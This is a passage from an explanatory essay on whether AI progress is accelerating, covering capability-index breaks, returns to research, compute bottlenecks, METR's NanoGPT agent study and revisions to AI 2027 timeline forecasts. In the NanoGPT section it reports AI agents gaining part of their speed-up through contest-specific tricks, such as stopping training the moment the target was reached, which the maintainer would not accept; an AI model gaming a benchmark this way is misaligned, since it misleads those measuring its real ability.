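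dprkay's best guess is that Anthropic improved about 1.5 times as fast for much of 2026 and reached twice the old rate only recently. That would be a series of ever steeper lines, which amounts to superexponential growth. But the error bars are large, and dprkay considers it possible that the whole pattern is noise that happens to match what people expected. Outsiders can't check, because Anthropic did not let METR share most of the data.

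In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist considers the Anthropic result alongside the 2024 break in the ECI and reaches a different conclusion, that the 2024 break was a break in OpenAI's models. OpenAI sped up, overtook its competitors and then held most of the records, so its trend became the trend of the whole field. Anthropic's models did not speed up until late 2025, when they too went from one steady rate of improvement to another roughly twice as fast. Since Anthropic had been improving slightly faster than OpenAI before either break, it was faster again after both, and caught up.

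On this account, each company sped up once. nostalgebraist therefore asks why Anthropic's later break should need a new cause. Many people credit it to AI coding agents, but nobody gave that explanation for OpenAI's break, which came when agents were still poor. Large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning could have produced both breaks, if it reached Anthropic about a year later.

Epoch AI's published scores mostly support the claim about timing:

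| Company | Period | ECI points a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, March 2022 to May 2024 | 4.5 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o to GPT-5, May 2024 to August 2025 | 17.5 |
| Anthropic | Claude 2 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, July 2023 to June 2024 | 11.5 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5, June 2024 to September 2025 | 12.9 |

Anthropic's rate barely changed in 2024. OpenAI's rose almost fourfold rather than twofold, but this depends on GPT-3.5's score, which is poorly measured. If that score were at the bottom of its confidence interval, OpenAI's earlier rate would be 11 points a year and the increase would be only about 1.6-fold.

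The explanation for the break is more doubtful than its timing. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could already reason at length in February 2025, well before the break in Anthropic's trend, so nostalgebraist's account holds only if the break came from the scale of reinforcement learning rather than the arrival of reasoning models. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up, but Anthropic could still have moved a larger share of its compute to reinforcement learning.

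A record of the best model at each date can also mislead. Suppose that two companies start with equal scores in January 2023. The first improves by 7 points a year and switches to 14 in mid-2024. The second improves by 9 points a year and switches to 18 in October 2025. The second company leads until early 2025, the first leads until mid-2026, and then the second leads again. The record therefore rises by 9 points a year, then 14, then 18, so it accelerates twice even though each company accelerated only once. A smooth curve through such a record could easily look like a hyperbola.

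This mistake is easy to make with the real figures, which combine increases from different companies. Growth was 8 and then 15 points a year on Epoch AI's index, and 29 on Anthropic's. The rise from 8 to 15 came mainly from OpenAI and the rise from 15 to 29 from Anthropic, and neither company's own record shows the whole sequence. Together, the three figures look like a rate that nearly doubles every two years or less, and the last is not far from the roughly 24 points that the hyperbola with p = 1.2 would add between October 2025 and October 2026.

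The apparent acceleration in frontier AI companies' revenue has a similar problem. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, attributes it to Anthropic, and thinks Anthropic's growth might slow to the field's rate now that it has caught up with OpenAI.

### Successive S-curves

A long record of progress can look exponential even if each new technique speeds up progress only for a while. Ge and colleagues' model with two logistic curves was one version of this idea, but the pattern is easier to see on a scale such as the ECI, where the contributions of different techniques add up.

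Suppose each technique's contribution follows an S-curve that levels off at 10 points and takes two years to go from 10% to 90% of that gain. If a new technique starts every year, the total rises by an average of 10 points a year, and the slope stays within about half a percent of that average. In practice, measurements could not distinguish this from a straight line, even though every technique reaches a ceiling. If a new technique starts every two years, the slope varies by about 20% above and below its average. If one starts every three years, the slope ranges from less than half its average to more than one and a half times its average, and the steps become obvious.

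Such a series speeds up if techniques arrive more often or each adds more. One 10-point technique every 15 months adds 8 points a year, and one every 8 months adds 15. These are the rates before and after Epoch AI's break. Techniques that still arrived every 15 months but added about 19 points each would also raise the rate to 15 points a year. If the intervals kept shrinking, the total would curve upwards and could even approach a singularity.

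A single large technique could also produce a temporary speed-up. Reinforcement learning is a plausible example. Developers at first used very little computing power for it compared with pretraining, so they could increase that amount much faster than their total supply. That can continue only until reinforcement learning takes up most of the supply. dprkay thinks its share is already very high and may be impossible to double again. If the index had risen by 15 points a year for two years and then returned to 8, it would have ended up 14 points above the old trend, nearly two years ahead but rising no faster than before.

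The opposite breaks in ability and loss fit this picture well. Reinforcement learning could have kept progress going while pretraining stalled, and pretraining could have recovered as the gains from reinforcement learning slowed, keeping the ECI's trend steady. But nobody has shown that those gains did slow. The steady trend could also be a product of how the index is built. dprkay points out that people create new benchmarks in response to what models can do, and developers train models with the benchmarks in mind, which might bias the ECI towards straight lines.

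### Telling new techniques from feedback

The two explanations imply different patterns at other companies. If the cause is a new technique, each competitor should have its own break followed by a steady rate, since companies usually adopt techniques at different times. If the cause is help from AI coding tools, it should reach several companies at about the same time, since many of the tools are on sale, and its effect should grow as the tools improve. Separate index and loss series for each company, with the dates it adopted the main techniques and tools, would therefore be more useful than a longer record of the best model. Only OpenAI and Anthropic have published their loss, and Anthropic's full index is private.

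Reinforcement learning should also produce a narrower acceleration than faster research would. It helps most where a computer can check the answer, whereas faster research should also improve pretraining, benchmarks that developers don't target, and algorithms in general. The flat WeirdML trend therefore favours a specific technique as the explanation, while the fall in OpenAI's loss could be a sign of a broader acceleration.

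METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) looked for faster progress in algorithms by examining historical records for seven problems, including training a small language model, compressing text, playing chess and multiplying matrices. Language models had contributed to the records for two of them. None showed a clear change of slope like those in the discovery of mathematical results and software vulnerabilities. This is some evidence against a broad feedback loop by mid-2026, though AI companies put far more effort into their private methods than anyone puts into these public records.

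Growth in inputs also has to be separated out, because more researchers and more computing power can steepen a curve without any feedback from AI. dprkay guesses that the number of researchers working on capabilities grows by a factor of 1.5 to 2 each year. Of the 11 Anthropic researchers whom METR quoted, one named hiring as the biggest factor in the speed-up, and another named it as one of the two biggest.

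Successive techniques and feedback could also both drive progress, if AI helps researchers find each new technique sooner. Progress would then consist of S-curves that start closer and closer together. To detect this, a forecaster would need at least three breaks at one company, because it takes three to give two intervals to compare. On nostalgebraist's reading, OpenAI and Anthropic have had one break each.

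## Direct measurements of AI's effect on AI research

Researchers can look for the feedback loop directly instead of waiting for more breaks in the trend. They need to know how much progress a given increase in research effort produces, and how much effort AI adds. Both are hard to measure from outside AI companies.

### Returns to research

If AI did all AI research, Jones's equation would give hyperbolic growth whenever the returns to research, λ/β, exceeded 1. Economists can estimate this ratio without knowing λ or β separately. If AI's efficiency has grown at a steady rate, the gain from added research effort must have exactly offset the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. It follows that

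λ/β = (growth rate of efficiency)/(growth rate of research effort)

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, assume that research effort and efficiency both triple every year. Tripling efficiency means that developers need a third as much computing power to train a model of the same ability. Both growth rates are then ln 3, so the returns to research effort, which are the ratio of efficiency growth to effort growth, are exactly 1.

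This would put AI right on the boundary, but the result depends on the estimate of efficiency growth. The paper lists several other estimates, which give very different returns if effort still triples every year.

| What the estimate covers | Efficiency growth per year | Implied returns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pretraining of small models | 1.5-fold | 0.37 |
| Pretraining at frontier scale | 2.5-fold | 0.83 |
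| Pretraining, the value they use | 3-fold | 1 |
| All stages of development | 3.5-fold | 1.14 |
| All stages, highest estimate | 10-fold | 2.1 |

The growth of research effort is uncertain too. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run AI coding systems had grown a hundredfold in six months. If total effort is now growing much faster than before, the formula does not strictly apply, because it assumes steady growth.

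Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found in 2020 that fields such as farming, drug development and computer hardware needed more and more research to sustain the same rate of progress. This shows that β is above zero, but not whether it is larger than λ. Chips had returns of about 5, as calculated earlier, while the American data that Roodman used imply returns of no more than about a third. This range is so wide that other fields offer little guidance about AI. GovAI adds that Bloom's team measured research in dollars, which also pay for equipment. Extra AI labour without extra equipment would bring lower returns.

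*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), written for Epoch AI, estimates the returns to AI software research in two ways. One uses the number of published papers to measure research effort and gives central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9. The highest is for language models, with a 90% interval of 1.07 to 3.21. The intervals for computer vision (0.73 to 2.09) and reinforcement learning (0.38 to 2.71) both include 1, so returns in those fields could be above or below 1.

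Counting papers misses ideas from other fields, such as the "residual connections" in language models, which owe much to work on computer vision. Ho and Whitfill therefore also used OpenAI's growth since late 2022. Each year, its spending on computing power grew about 3.7-fold and its staff 2.3-fold, while efficiency tripled. Giving computing power two thirds of the weight, in line with its estimated share of spending, puts the returns at 0.96. But OpenAI also benefited from academic research, where staff and computing power probably grew more slowly, so including that research would raise the estimate.

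All these estimates come from years when computing power was growing fast. GovAI warns that this may have made the returns look too high, because some software improvements help large models much more than small ones. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, is an example. But most estimates leave out improvements made after pretraining, which could make the returns look too low. Eth and Davidson's 2025 report on AI software, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, also concludes that β is above zero.

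Even an exact value for λ/β would not show how quickly progress would accelerate, because that depends on the difference between λ and β. GovAI averaged Ho and Whitfill's results and got λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. If efficiency now doubles every 4.5 months, each doubling under full automation would take 76% as long as the one before, and progress would be ten times as fast after about 17 months. But a λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress, which Jones's theory rules out. With the same ratio but λ at its maximum of 1, progress would take about 23 months to become ten times as fast.

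### How much effort AI adds

Those calculations assume that research effort doubles whenever efficiency does, as it would if AI did all the research. To describe the loop as it is now, Cunningham and colleagues multiply three numbers: the returns to research, the proportional rise in research effort for each extra ECI point, and the number of ECI points that a given gain in efficiency adds. If the product is above 1, AI progress can keep accelerating without more people or chips.

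They estimate that each doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 ECI points. With returns of 1, research effort then has to rise by at least 15% per point, or double every 4.5 points. **They roughly estimate that it actually rises by 9% per point**, so a doubling of efficiency raises research effort by only about 48%.

The 9% estimate starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when AI's effect on engineers' productivity was not clearly above zero. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. Anthropic staff have since reported that Claude Mythos Preview makes them about four times as productive, and a fourfold gain spread over 16 points is 9% per point. This calculation combines one model's score with a survey about another. It also averages over a period in which AI became steadily more useful, so the latest points may have added more than 9% each. But it treats any gain in staff productivity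 as an equal gain in total research effort, which overstates the effect because research also needs computing power.

The conclusion that the loop is still too weak also depends on the assumed returns. If efficiency grew tenfold a year, returns of 2.1 would lower the threshold to 7%, so a 9% rise would exceed it. With returns of 0.83, the threshold would be 18%.

The fourfold productivity gain is doubtful. In a July 2026 review of such estimates, METR contrasts it with a gain of about twofold in its own survey of technical workers, and notes that both reports urge great caution. In a 2025 METR study, AI tools made experienced programmers less productive, and Todd points out that the programmers greatly overestimated how much the tools had helped. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimates that the true gain from Mythos Preview is about 1.6-fold.

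Counting AI's output avoids the problem of self-reports, but it does not measure progress. Anthropic says that its engineers merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. By May, AI was writing more than 80% of its approved code. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March to 26% in August. These figures show how fast Anthropic is automating, but eight times as much code does not necessarily contain eight times as many useful ideas.

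Progress also speeds up by less than researchers' productivity does, because they still share the same chips. Todd estimates that a 1.6-fold gain in labour productivity makes overall progress about 1.2 times as fast, and Anthropic estimates that a fourfold gain would make it less than twice as fast. These figures are close to what Ho and Whitfill's spending shares imply. If labour counts for one third of research effort, a 1.6-fold productivity gain makes progress 1.6^(1/3), or about 1.17, times as fast, and a fourfold gain makes it about 1.59 times as fast.

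### AI agents on research problems

METR's July study compared AI agents with people on the same problem and budget, whereas surveys ask people to guess how they would have done without AI. Agents usually do better with a small budget, but they soon stop finding improvements, and people overtake them. METR calls the budget at which the two perform equally well the agent's **expenditure horizon**.

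The problem was the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on eight H100 chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contestants set 82 records and cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR had earlier analysed 77 of the records and found that contestants set the first ones mostly by borrowing known techniques, and later ones increasingly by using new ideas. For each 1% gain in speed, an original change took roughly eight times as much work as a borrowed one.

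METR concluded that people need about 16 hours for each 1% improvement, based on interviews with two leading contestants and an AI model's estimates for every record since January 2025. At $150 an hour, that is roughly $2,500. The cost stayed about the same while training speed doubled. Taken literally, this would mean that ideas were not getting harder to find, so β would be close to zero and the returns to research would be very large. METR doubts that this pattern would hold over a wider range, and its count of hours leaves out the outside research that some contestants built on.

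METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on the record from March 2026. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 found no improvement that held up on retesting. The other four had expenditure horizons between $600 and $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with a speed-up of about 1.5%, and GPT-5.5 achieved about 1%. One or two human contributions typically achieve as much. People had put a total of about $250,000 worth of labour into the contest.

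The horizons depend heavily on the estimated cost of human work:

| Assumed human cost of a 1% improvement | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

The contest's maintainer would have accepted only about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and 50% of GPT-5.5's. Some of the rest came from tricks that would be useless elsewhere, such as stopping the training run as soon as the model first reached the target. The maintainer described most of the agents' changes as "fiddling with knobs".

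The contest is also much easier to automate than frontier research. It has a single, clear goal, and a test takes less than two minutes, whereas testing a new pretraining method on a frontier model can cost millions of dollars. If agents contribute little even here, they probably contributed little to pretraining research on their own in mid-2026. But the study did not test people and agents working together, which is how companies mostly use AI. The agents also started from a record that already included some AI-made improvements, so other AI systems may have already found the easiest ones.

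Experiments accounted for 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, and METR thinks the agents used them inefficiently. Better software for managing the experiments would probably make the agents much cheaper to run, but METR does not expect it to increase the maximum speed-up they can achieve.

Anthropic has tested research judgement more directly, by comparing Claude's decisions in AI research with those of human researchers. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Mythos Preview did better than the humans 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. These figures don't measure how much faster the research would go.

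### Can research labour replace computing power?

However good AI researchers become, they will still need chips to test their ideas. Epoch AI estimates that about 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments, and 10% to the final training runs of its products. Researchers disagree about whether a much larger supply of AI labour could make up for a fixed supply of chips.

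Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If staff become 1% more expensive relative to computing power, a company that minimises its costs will use about σ percent more computing power per employee. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out what different values would mean for a feedback loop in software alone:

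- If σ is above 1, labour can replace computing power, and the usual condition for a singularity applies: λ must be greater than β.
- If σ is exactly 1, labour counts only in proportion to its share of spending. Ho and Whitfill's estimate of that share is one third, which divides all their estimates of the returns by three and puts them below 1. The 1.9 for language models becomes about 0.6.
- If σ is below 1, a fixed supply of chips puts a ceiling on research effort, however many AI researchers there are. A singularity is then possible only if β is negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find.

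To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became far cheaper relative to staff over that period, and the companies shifted their spending towards it. The resulting estimate of σ was 2.58, which would make a singularity possible.

They then assumed that researchers need experiments almost as large as the best current models. Because frontier models grew faster than chip prices fell, such experiments became more expensive relative to staff, yet the companies spent a growing share of their money on them. On this assumption, σ was -0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that labour cannot replace experiments at all. More efficient software would not help, since it makes experiments and frontier training runs cheaper in the same proportion.

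The second estimate is particularly weak. Whitfill and Wu had only one figure for the ratio of research to training compute, one third at OpenAI in 2024, and applied it to every company and year, so the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run never changes in their data. Epoch AI's figures imply that OpenAI used nine times as much compute for experiments as for final training runs, though the definitions may differ. Using the wrong ratio would not matter if the true ratio stayed constant, but both estimates could be wrong if it changed.

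Even if σ is below 1, the speed-up could be large. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Tom Davidson of Forethought considers a σ of about 0.83. With equal weights on labour and computing power, an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would make software progress about 30 times as fast. If computing power had two thirds of the weight, the same formula would give a maximum of about 7.6 times. With equal weights and a σ of 0.5, progress could at most double in speed. A shortage of chips could therefore prevent a singularity but still allow decades' worth of software progress within a few years.

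Davidson expects σ to be above 0.83. In a later discussion of the post, Davidson accepted a reader's argument that the ratio of labour to computing power has changed by orders of magnitude without either becoming a hard limit. That argument is weaker if research needs near-frontier experiments. The post also quotes Epoch AI's view that any acceleration would end once computing power became the bottleneck. Epoch AI said it knew of no good estimate of when that would happen.

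The NanoGPT contest offers some support for Davidson. The two contestants METR interviewed had each spent only about $3,000 to $4,000 on computing power for all their records, and one said ideas were the bottleneck. Muon, a training method invented in the contest, is now widely used, so ideas from small experiments can carry over to larger models.

Efficiency has improved faster at frontier scale than in small models, which suggests that many ideas help only when researchers have more computing power. If so, progress could stall once the supply of chips stops growing. Cunningham and colleagues suggest another explanation, that researchers looked for methods that suit large models because they expected to have more chips. With a fixed supply, they might have found different methods, so historical data cannot show whether progress would stall. Ho and Whitfill propose an experiment that randomly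 assigns computing budgets to researchers.

### Training runs, chip supply and missing skills

Training a frontier model can take three months or more, which limits how fast any improvement that requires a new model can feed back into research. In GovAI's example of a tenfold speed-up, efficiency doubles in 4.5 months, then in 3.4, then in 2.6. The third doubling, which starts after about eight months, would have to take less time than a single training run takes now. Companies could improve the same model repeatedly after pretraining, or use more efficient methods to shorten the runs. GovAI says it is unclear how far either approach can go.

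Feedback through hardware is slower still, because new chip designs, factories and data centres take years. But the world's computing capacity has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. If that growth continues, it could keep progress going even with returns below 1. It is not guaranteed to continue; for example, local opposition stopped at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

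Davidson and three economists studied a broader loop that includes both software and hardware research in a 2026 paper, *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* They found that automating both fast enough could produce explosive growth even if some tasks remained hard to automate. This result is theoretical, and GovAI notes that nobody has data on which tasks will stay difficult or how much they will slow progress.

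GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced people can complete in hours or days. How much such gaps in AI's abilities matter depends on whether the rest of the research can advance without the missing skill. Suppose two processes each use half of the computing power needed to train a model, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient would make training 1.8 times as efficient, and no further improvement to it could bring the total gain above twofold. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of temporary acceleration a "growth spurt".

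### What measured returns can show

Returns above 1 are some evidence that automated research would accelerate, but even a perfect measurement of today's returns could not show whether it would reach a singularity. Ord argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that this depends on returns at every later level of AI and on how short each generation can become. Returns could stay at 1.4 until progress was ten times as fast, then fall below 1 as software approached physical limits. A feedback loop that is too weak today could also strengthen as AI learned to do more of the research.

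Ord also warns that growth is extremely sensitive to small differences near the boundary, where measurements are too noisy to show which side AI is on. For example, if λ is 0.8, a β of 0.75 gives returns of 1.07, and a β of 0.85 gives 0.94. Ho and Whitfill's intervals for computer vision and reinforcement learning include both values. If the first doubling of efficiency takes 4.5 months under full automation, the higher returns lead to a singularity after 11 years and the lower returns never do. But the first thousandfold gain in efficiency takes 39 months with the higher returns and 53 with the lower. Measured returns are therefore more useful for forecasting the next few years than for predicting a singularity.

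Repeated measurements would be more informative than a single estimate. Cunningham and colleagues want AI companies to publish how fast their efficiency is improving, how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI, and how many technical advances AI produces. They also suggest asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. Ord would add the generation times for pretraining and reinforcement learning to this list. If the gain in research effort rose from 9% to more than 15% per ECI point while generation times stayed the same, progress would probably accelerate.

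## What each curve implies for AI timelines

Neither the trends nor the measured returns to research identify a single curve, so a forecaster who needs a date has to assume one or divide the probability among several. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a blog reanalysis of METR's data, takes four trends that fit about equally well and extends each to the same two thresholds. The first is a time horizon of one month of human work, or about 167 hours, and the second is 125 years, which the post links to an AI system that could replace a company's programmers. The table gives the mean dates, with 95% intervals in brackets. The last column counts success on a randomly chosen task.

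| Trend in ability | One month, 50% success | 125 years, 50% success | 125 years, 80% success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | Sep 2028 (Mar 2028 – May 2029) | Jul 2032 (Jun 2031 – Oct 2033) | Aug 2034 (Apr 2033 – Feb 2036) |
| Power law | Jan 2028 (May 2027 – Jan 2029) | Jun 2030 (Dec 2028 – Jan 2033) | Sep 2031 (Sep 2029 – Mar 2035) |
| Quadratic | Nov 2027 (Mar 2027 – Oct 2028) | Dec 2029 (Jul 2028 – Mar 2032) | Dec 2030 (Feb 2029 – Dec 2033) |
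| Saturating | almost never | almost never | almost never |

The linear and quadratic trends reach one month only ten months apart, but they reach 125 years 31 months apart. Between the two thresholds lie about 10.5 doublings. At the linear trend's steady pace, each takes 4.3 months, while on the quadratic trend they average 2.4 months and keep getting shorter. **Among curves that keep rising, the choice matters little for a milestone a year or two away and a great deal for a distant one.**

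The threshold matters even more. On the linear trend, raising it from one month to 125 years delays the date by 46 months, and nobody knows which threshold is closer to what replacing programmers would take.

The saturating trend is an extreme case. It almost never reaches a time horizon of one month, which is less than four doublings above the 12 hours that METR estimated for Claude Opus 4.6, so it implies a plateau close to current levels. Expecting a much higher ceiling is therefore not a reason to give this curve more weight.

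### Putting weights on the curves

A forecaster might give the linear trend a weight of 40% and each of the other three curves 20%. The probability of having crossed 125 years by a given date is then the weighted sum of the four curves' probabilities for that date. The table gives this sum for three sets of weights. The figures are approximate because they are interpolated between the published means and intervals.

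| Linear / quadratic / power law / saturating | By end of 2030 | By end of 2033 | Ever | Median date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40 / 20 / 20 / 20 | 33% | 79% | 80% | March 2032 |
| 10 / 35 / 35 / 20 | 57% | 80% | 80% | August 2030 |
| 20 / 10 / 10 / 60 | 16% | 40% | 40% | none |

The first two forecasters disagree about the date by 19 months but agree on an 80% chance of ever crossing, because both put 20% on the saturating trend. The third divides the remaining weight in the same proportions as the first, yet has no median date at all. A median is the date by which the probability reaches 50%, and here it never rises above 40%. **The saturating curve's weight caps the probability of ever crossing, and the other weights mostly set the date.**

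The cap also affects the date somewhat. In the first example, raising the weight on the saturating curve from 20% to 40% and shrinking the others in proportion moves the median from March 2032 to November 2032. If a forecaster publishes only a median, readers therefore can't separate the forecaster's belief about how fast progress will be from their belief about whether it will stop first.

In the post's example, a forecaster who believes in superexponential growth splits the weight evenly between the quadratic and the power law. For 50% success, the average of the two means is March 2030. The forecaster has also assumed, perhaps without noticing, that a plateau is impossible.

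The one-month threshold offers an early test. If no model had reached it by May 2029, the first forecaster's weight on the saturating trend should rise from 20% to more than 90%, since the other three trends would almost certainly have reached it by then. But this test requires measuring a month-long horizon, which METR's old suite could not do. The intervals are also too narrow, as the author admits, because the model treats the human task times as exact.

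### How AI 2027 used an accelerating horizon

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known forecast based on an accelerating curve. In its scenario, AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. According to a later note on the scenario, 2027 was the most likely single year, and the team's medians were somewhat later. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* gave lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median as 2028 and suggested reading the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile fast case.

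One of the models behind the scenario extended METR's time horizon to the length it assumed a "superhuman coder" would need. Such a system would match a company's programming staff if the staff were 30 times as large and everyone on it were as good as the company's best programmer but 30 times as fast. With median settings, the model reached this level in January 2027 if growth was superexponential and in September 2028 if it was exponential. Even the "exponential" version accelerated somewhat, because it also included AI speeding up AI research.

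In the superexponential version, each doubling of the horizon takes less time than the last. Suppose the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before it. Infinitely many doublings then take a total of 4/0.1 = 40 months. This curve is a hyperbola with a feedback exponent of about 1.15, since 2^-0.15 ≈ 0.9.

If a modeller fixes in advance the first doubling time of such a curve and how quickly later doublings shorten, today's measured horizon hardly affects the forecast. Starting from a four-hour horizon, the curve reaches 125 years after about 33 months. Starting from 15 milliseconds, about a million times less, it takes 39 months. An exponential with four-month doublings would need more than six extra years to make up the same difference. When readers raised this problem, the modellers replied that they would have assumed weaker acceleration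 if they had started from a shorter horizon. That is reasonable, but it means that much of the forecast came from their judgement, although it appeared to come from the trend.

The argument for acceleration does not depend on the recent data. The premise is that some future AI systems will outperform people at tasks of every length. By that standard the time horizon must eventually become infinite, whereas an exponential curve stays finite at every date. Eli Lifland, who led the modelling, also thought that extending the horizon from 100 years to 1,000 would probably be much easier than extending it from one day to ten.

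A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog objected that superhuman ability does not require an infinite horizon. An engineer who spends a quarter of a 40-year career programming does about ten years of programming, so 80% reliability on ten-year tasks would exceed what any one person could do. An exponential can reach ten years, and on the log-linear trend it would do so about 16 months before reaching 125 years. The argument from infinity also does not establish when the acceleration begins, and the forecast dates depend on whether it starts at a horizon of, for example, a day or a century.

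### Criticism of the model

In June 2025, the pseudonymous blogger titotal published the main attack, *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. Much of it criticized the superexponential curve as arbitrary and without empirical support. *The practical value of flawed models*, a response by another forecaster, agreed that the curve was unjustified but defended using imperfect models to make decisions. The forecaster had already set the probability of superexponential growth to about zero when trying out the code.

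Lifland and Kokotajlo paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes, and agreed that their choice of function was fairly arbitrary and that a graph they had publicised did not represent the model's typical path. They kept the superexponential option, which Lifland had given a 45% probability, because they thought it was better to estimate an important effect by judgement than to leave it out for lack of data. Lifland added that anyone who confidently rejected inherent acceleration should consider superhuman coders by the end of 2027 much less likely, though still more than 10% likely if the rest of the model was right.

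The four trends fit METR's data about equally well, which supports titotal on the narrower point. But the data don't show that the horizon is growing exponentially, either. Setting the chance of acceleration to zero is as strong an assumption as setting it to 100%.

### The model of December 2025

The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, replaced its model at the end of 2025. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) has three stages:

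1. AI automates coding. The milestone is an Automated Coder, an AI that a company would rather keep than its entire coding staff.
2. AI acquires "research taste", the skill of choosing research directions and learning from experiments, until it matches the best human researcher.
3. Fully automated research drives progress towards superintelligence, until it levels off at the limits of intelligence.

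The first stage still extends METR's time-horizon trend superexponentially by default, though users can choose another curve. As in the old model, the acceleration depends on effective compute (computing power combined with better algorithms) rather than calendar time. If the supply of chips grows more slowly, the horizon does too.

With Lifland's median settings, the new model put the superhuman coder in December 2031, almost five years later than the old model's January 2027. Both models used superexponential growth, so the choice of curve cannot explain the change. The team attributed about two years to a smaller speed-up from AI-assisted research before full automation, and about one year each to slower growth in computing power and staff, to the need for experiments, and to revised estimates of the horizon trend. Switching from superexponential to exponential growth in the old model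 delayed the date by 20 months.

The curve mattered more with Kokotajlo's settings. A pure exponential delayed the Automated Coder by five years, to 2034. But if the horizon doubled every four months, as it had recently, even an exponential reached it in 2030. So the current slope can matter almost as much as the shape. Kokotajlo leaned against reading the recent speed-up as the start of a singularity, since progress on other benchmarks had sped up too and a temporary expansion of reinforcement learning could explain it.

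The model's later stages are less explosive than its reputation might suggest. The team asked whether improvements in research taste alone, without more chips or better coding, would make each doubling of AI's contribution to research faster than the last. In the median case, each doubling took 20% longer than the one before, which corresponds to a feedback exponent of about 0.74. Doublings got faster in 38% of simulations, and in 17% they shortened at least as quickly as in AI 2027, where each took about 0.7 times as long as the one before. Many simulations still reached superintelligence because computing power kept growing. In some, the explosion stalled until more computing power arrived.

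### Revisions in 2026

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both had previously estimated that the time horizon doubled every 5.5 months, which Kokotajlo shortened to 4 months and Lifland to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the horizon an Automated Coder would need, at 80% success, from three years to one.

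By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wanted a measure that depended less on the shape of the curve. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, they called the dispute over whether horizons grow superexponentially one of the old method's "huge weaknesses". They preferred coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. They extrapolated uplift minus 1, so that a tool with no effect scores zero.

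Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 at the Automated Coder. Uplift minus 1 then has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the Automated Coder at about May 2028. If each doubling took 10% less time than the last, the wait would fall to 18 months. For a horizon growing from 12 hours to 125 years, with a first doubling of four months, the same assumption cuts the wait from 57 months to 31. The shape of the curve matters much less for uplift because fewer doublings remain.

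Nobody has measured uplift well. Kokotajlo considered 1.04 something like a lower bound, and the same calculation starting from that value gives spring 2030. The AI Futures Project also used a third method, based on revenue, and found it encouraging that all three gave similar dates. But the same people chose the inputs for all three, and the project conceded that it might have been biased towards its existing views.

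A much larger revision followed on 10 November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher, the milestone at the end of the second stage, would probably arrive in 2027. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development. The main reason for the revision was METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. From this, the team calculated a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. Even the most aggressive of their August forecasts had given less than a 4% chance of that much acceleration by November.

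At this range, the shape of the curve had little influence on the forecast. A linear extrapolation of recent progress in research taste gave July or September 2027, and an exponential extrapolation of self-reported productivity gave mid-2028. The full model, which includes feedback, gave February 2027 when the team kept only the simulations that matched the November figure. The forecast therefore depends mostly on whether the 1.7 figure is right.

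Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, doubts that help from AI explains the recent speedup in AI progress. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as a major cause, but not faster growth in compute for experiments. If experiment compute had grown at twice its usual rate, one model implies that overall progress would be 1.24 times as fast without any extra help from AI. Tadepalli also examined what reports of very large productivity gains would imply. If AI made every researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best models. Asked a similar question, the median OpenAI researcher would give up 40% of headcount to use current AI instead of GPT-5.2, which implies a gain of about 1.3-fold.

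The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz took a position in between. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 not far below 50% and agreed with the direction of the revision.

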